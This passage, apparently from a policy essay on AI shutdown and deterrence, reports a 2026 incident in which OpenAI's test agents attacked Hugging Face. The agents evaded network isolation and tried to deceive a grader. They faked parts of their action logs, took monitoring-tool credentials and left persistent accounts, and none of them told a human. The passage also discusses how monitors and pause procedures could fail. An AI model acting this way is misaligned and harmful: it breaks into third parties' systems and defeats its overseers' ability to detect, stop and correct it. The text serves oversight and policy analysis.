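Lieu replies that companies currently have no legal duty to keep any means of shutting their systems down, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). A minimum standard is better than that, provided somebody tests it. Newsom's order asked experts to consider ongoing independent checks that a switch works, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reported. A useful check would cut off a running agent without telling it to stop, then look for anything it had left running elsewhere.

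Stopping a widely used system also causes harm. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds would exempt most such software, but a prescription tool built on a large developer's model would stop working if the government shut that model down. Fable's withdrawal was less disruptive because it had been available for only three days and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models.

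The bill tries to limit disruption by letting officials start with a small step and letting them require a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Suppose that every ten years there is one real emergency and 20 false alarms. If each false alarm led to a full shutdown costing $1 billion, the total would be $20 billion. If officials instead imposed a limit costing $50 million while they investigated, the total would be $1 billion. This works only if the first step contains the danger during the investigation. Limiting new customers, for example, would not stop an agent that was already breaking into other computers.

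SB 1047 similarly required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Neither that bill nor the AI Kill Switch Act specifies the order in which to halt the parts of a system, though the wrong order could leave an agent's program running or destroy records that investigators need.

Perez would require each company that controls part of an AI agent, from the model to the servers, to keep the ability to stop its own part. A public authority could order cloud providers to act in an emergency, and regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to see the evidence. He also wants backups and plans for repairing the damage, because he expects some stops to come too late or halt only part of a system. His proposal would give more people a reason to prepare, but they would still have to identify the system causing the harm before they knew whom to call.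 When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's defenders stopped them without knowing whose agents they were.

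## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and three outside researchers published their own findings. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that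 OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to the public.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **12 May** | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal server |
| **26 May** | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| **27 June** | A monitoring alert leads staff to the agents, but they let the test continue |
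| **4–5 July** | The agents' traffic crashes the server, and staff find that agents have taken control of it |
| **7 July** | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests on a rebuilt server |
| **8 July** | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
| **11–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
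| **19 July** | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that are breaking into its own systems |
| **20 July** | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| **21 July** | OpenAI announces its role |
| **23–29 July** | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its close relatives |

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work because it wanted to measure its models at their most capable. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

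The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed an automatic grader would check how they had obtained a flag and fail anyone who cheated. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead they spent days trying to deceive the grader, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to find out how the grader worked.

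The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things," according to Fortune (2026).

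### How 1,200 agents came to cooperate

OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks and meant to keep them apart. One agent, stuck on a task it had judged impossible, left a request for help where other agents might find it. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting on the same message board. They divided the work, and one agent with an unusually large computing budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began publishing digital keys so others could check who had signed a message.

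Agents could share discoveries without hurting their own scores, because one agent's success did not reduce another's. Sellers in a cartel, by contrast, can gain by undercutting each other. Some agents even ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. OpenAI attributes this cooperation partly to training in which it rewarded agents for working together through an official tool.

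The agents also interfered with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a message in which one agent complains that another's programs are blocking its work and that requests to pause have gone unanswered.

None of the agents told a person what was happening. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six in which an agent considered doing so. One of these agents noted that it had no user to notify, and another decided that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. This counts against David Brin's hope that AIs would police one another.

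It also supports the earlier warning about plots among copies. In that example, each recruit had an independent 5% chance of reporting the plot, so the chance that none of 700 recruits would report it is 0.95⁷⁰⁰, or about one in four quadrillion. The real agents were far from independent because nearly all of them ran on the same model. They also had no obvious way to report anything and no reward for doing so. Developers could provide both, but copies of one model might still all keep quiet.

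### Warnings that did not stop the test

Isolation was the first control to fail. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct access to the internet, but they all downloaded software through one internal service that was connected to it. The agents found ways to use this service to communicate with each other and to reach the internet.

OpenAI's monitoring worked better than its staff's response to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, an alert led on-call staff to the test and to the agents' use of the server as a message board, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

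On 5 July the agents' activity crashed the server. This time responders took it offline, removed the passwords, closed the known weakness and investigated the incident as a security breach. But those leading the response did not understand that agents were using the server to organise, although colleagues had seen some of this six weeks earlier. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

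No law or court prevented OpenAI from ending the test at any of these points. The problem was much the same as at Knight Capital, where nobody read the warning emails. An alert helps only if someone who can stop the system understands it.

### How Hugging Face ended the intrusion

Hugging Face controlled the computers under attack but not the agents. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real threats from harmless alerts, connected the signs of an intrusion. Staff closed the weaknesses, revoked the stolen passwords and rebuilt the damaged machines. The agents were inside the systems for about two days, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts took longer to reach someone in July.

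Luck may have helped Hugging Face lock the agents out on 13 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. By the time of the lockout, the attack was much weaker than it had been on 11 July. Hugging Face's success is good evidence that defenders can expel agents without knowing who runs them, but weaker evidence that they could expel the whole group at full strength.

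Hugging Face then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what the agents had done. The commercial models it tried first refused its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. It could rely on this model because no outside company could block its requests. The same lack of outside control makes open-weight models hard to shut down.

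The analysis did not reveal who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those passwords during its response to the attack.

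Attributing the attack therefore took nine days from the first break-in, and depended on OpenAI looking for evidence against itself and sharing what it found. Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server, so Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack itself. An anonymous operator using rented computers would probably have left much less evidence.

### How long OpenAI took to stop its agents

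By 19 July the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. A monitoring alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents gained full control of a group of research computers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Such access could help a system disable its enforcer. If the agents had used the credentials to disable the tool, it might not have sent the next alert. OpenAI's report does not say that they tried to do this.

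Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different research model. They regained control of the shared server using keys and code that earlier agents had left there. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed this material, so OpenAI also had to clean up what they had left. On 20 July, its staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and closed 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

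By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of research models behind most of the attack. They then found one more version, which they shut down on 29 July. Stopping all the models took ten days from the alert, although OpenAI owned them and wanted them off. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which suggests it had no quick way to do so in July.

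### Would automatic approval have prevented it?

The agents in the ExploitGym tests ran without the automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI later gave the reviewer records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In preliminary experiments, Codex's normal software and instructions also cut the rate at which agents attacked computers outside their task by more than 99%.

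OpenAI ran these experiments on its own products after the attack, when it knew what to look for, so an unfamiliar attack might get through more often. A flag also has to block the action, because the test continued after the alert of 27 June even though that alert was correct.

The company's new procedure deals with that weakness. A monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the agents, whereas in June staff who were unsure let them continue.

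These agents can still do a lot in an hour. On 11 July they obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and by 05:04 they had shared working passwords with the whole group. To prevent this, the procedure would have had to begin before the break-in. OpenAI says it would have, because the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day earlier.

That estimate depends on agents writing down what they are doing. These agents usually did, and Wijk and colleagues found that they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while trying to fake the record of their actions. Agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might be more guarded.

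The agents asked one another to approve some actions. One found that it could send email from a computer the group had taken over, and asked the others whether it should write to a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another refused because this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent complied. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead. The agents giving approval could block individual steps, but they had no reason to end the attack because they were taking part in it.

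### Did the agents fear any consequences?

The agents took one penalty very seriously, which was that the grader would supposedly disqualify anyone who cheated. This threat made them more secretive but did not make them honest. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in faking small parts of those records.

The deterrence condition p × S > g explains why. S is the loss that punishment adds. An agent with an impossible task would score nothing whether it stayed honest or the grader caught it cheating, so S was zero. Even certain detection could not have deterred it. The grader's check only meant that the agent had to hide its cheating to gain from it. A small reward for correctly reporting that a task was impossible would have given the agents something to lose, and less reason to look for a way around the test.

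The agents showed little sign of considering legal or reputational consequences. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, so "We should continue." The agents' attempts at concealment mostly targeted automatic checks. The investigators found only rare, weak signs of an agent trying to avoid detection by people, such as describing a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms.

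Agents occasionally held back because of ethical doubts. One, a rare exception, identified the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another continued but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Kolt's law-abiding agent would behave like the one that refused.

One agent did not recognize even being locked out as a punishment. When Hugging Face cut off access, the agent supposed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

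This is weak evidence that fear of the law played no part. None of the seven questions in the investigation was specifically about it, and the researchers mostly searched for deception and for awareness that the attack was out of bounds. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report.

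### What the attack cost OpenAI

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

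American computer-crime law mainly punishes people who break into computers intentionally, so it is hard to apply when no person directed the break-in. A claim that OpenAI had been careless would fit better, given the warnings in May and June. But compensation for a few days of repairs would matter little to a company of OpenAI's size. The attack resembles the near misses for which Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages.

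In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of the month, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). That investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the attack cannot have originally prompted it.

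Customers do not seem to have left in large numbers. The Business Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI's revenue had passed $40 billion a year, up from just over $20 billion in 2025. In late September Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Both 2026 figures are unconfirmed. Even if they are right, the attack may have hurt OpenAI's reputation, because revenue might have grown faster without it and can rise even when some customers leave. OpenAI also began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, which may have raised revenue. As with Volkswagen, sales are a poor measure of what customers think of a company's conduct.

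### What the pressure changed

OpenAI accepted some restrictions that slowed its own work. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack, and it later delayed training runs for its most advanced models. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in training got round an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would suspend other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. Days later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably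 stayed within its authorisation.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to outside pressure. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since agents had broken into its network as well as Hugging Face's, and it paused before anybody had fined it. But it also faced public criticism and had business customers to reassure, and a company with less to lose might have carried on.

The agents could not attack anyone while their models were paused, but the pauses did not make them more careful. The September incident came two months after the attack, when OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent another attack and had already tightened its security. The threat of losses had led OpenAI to take precautions, but the company still could not reliably change how its systems behaved.

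A model also learns from a Senate inquiry only if its developer trains it on the lesson. OpenAI says it is now training models to recognise the harm that unauthorised access can do to others. The test results for GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that such training was not yet reliable in September.

The White House accord required OpenAI to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. The auditor should also examine what staff do after an alert, because in June the test continued even though the monitoring had worked.
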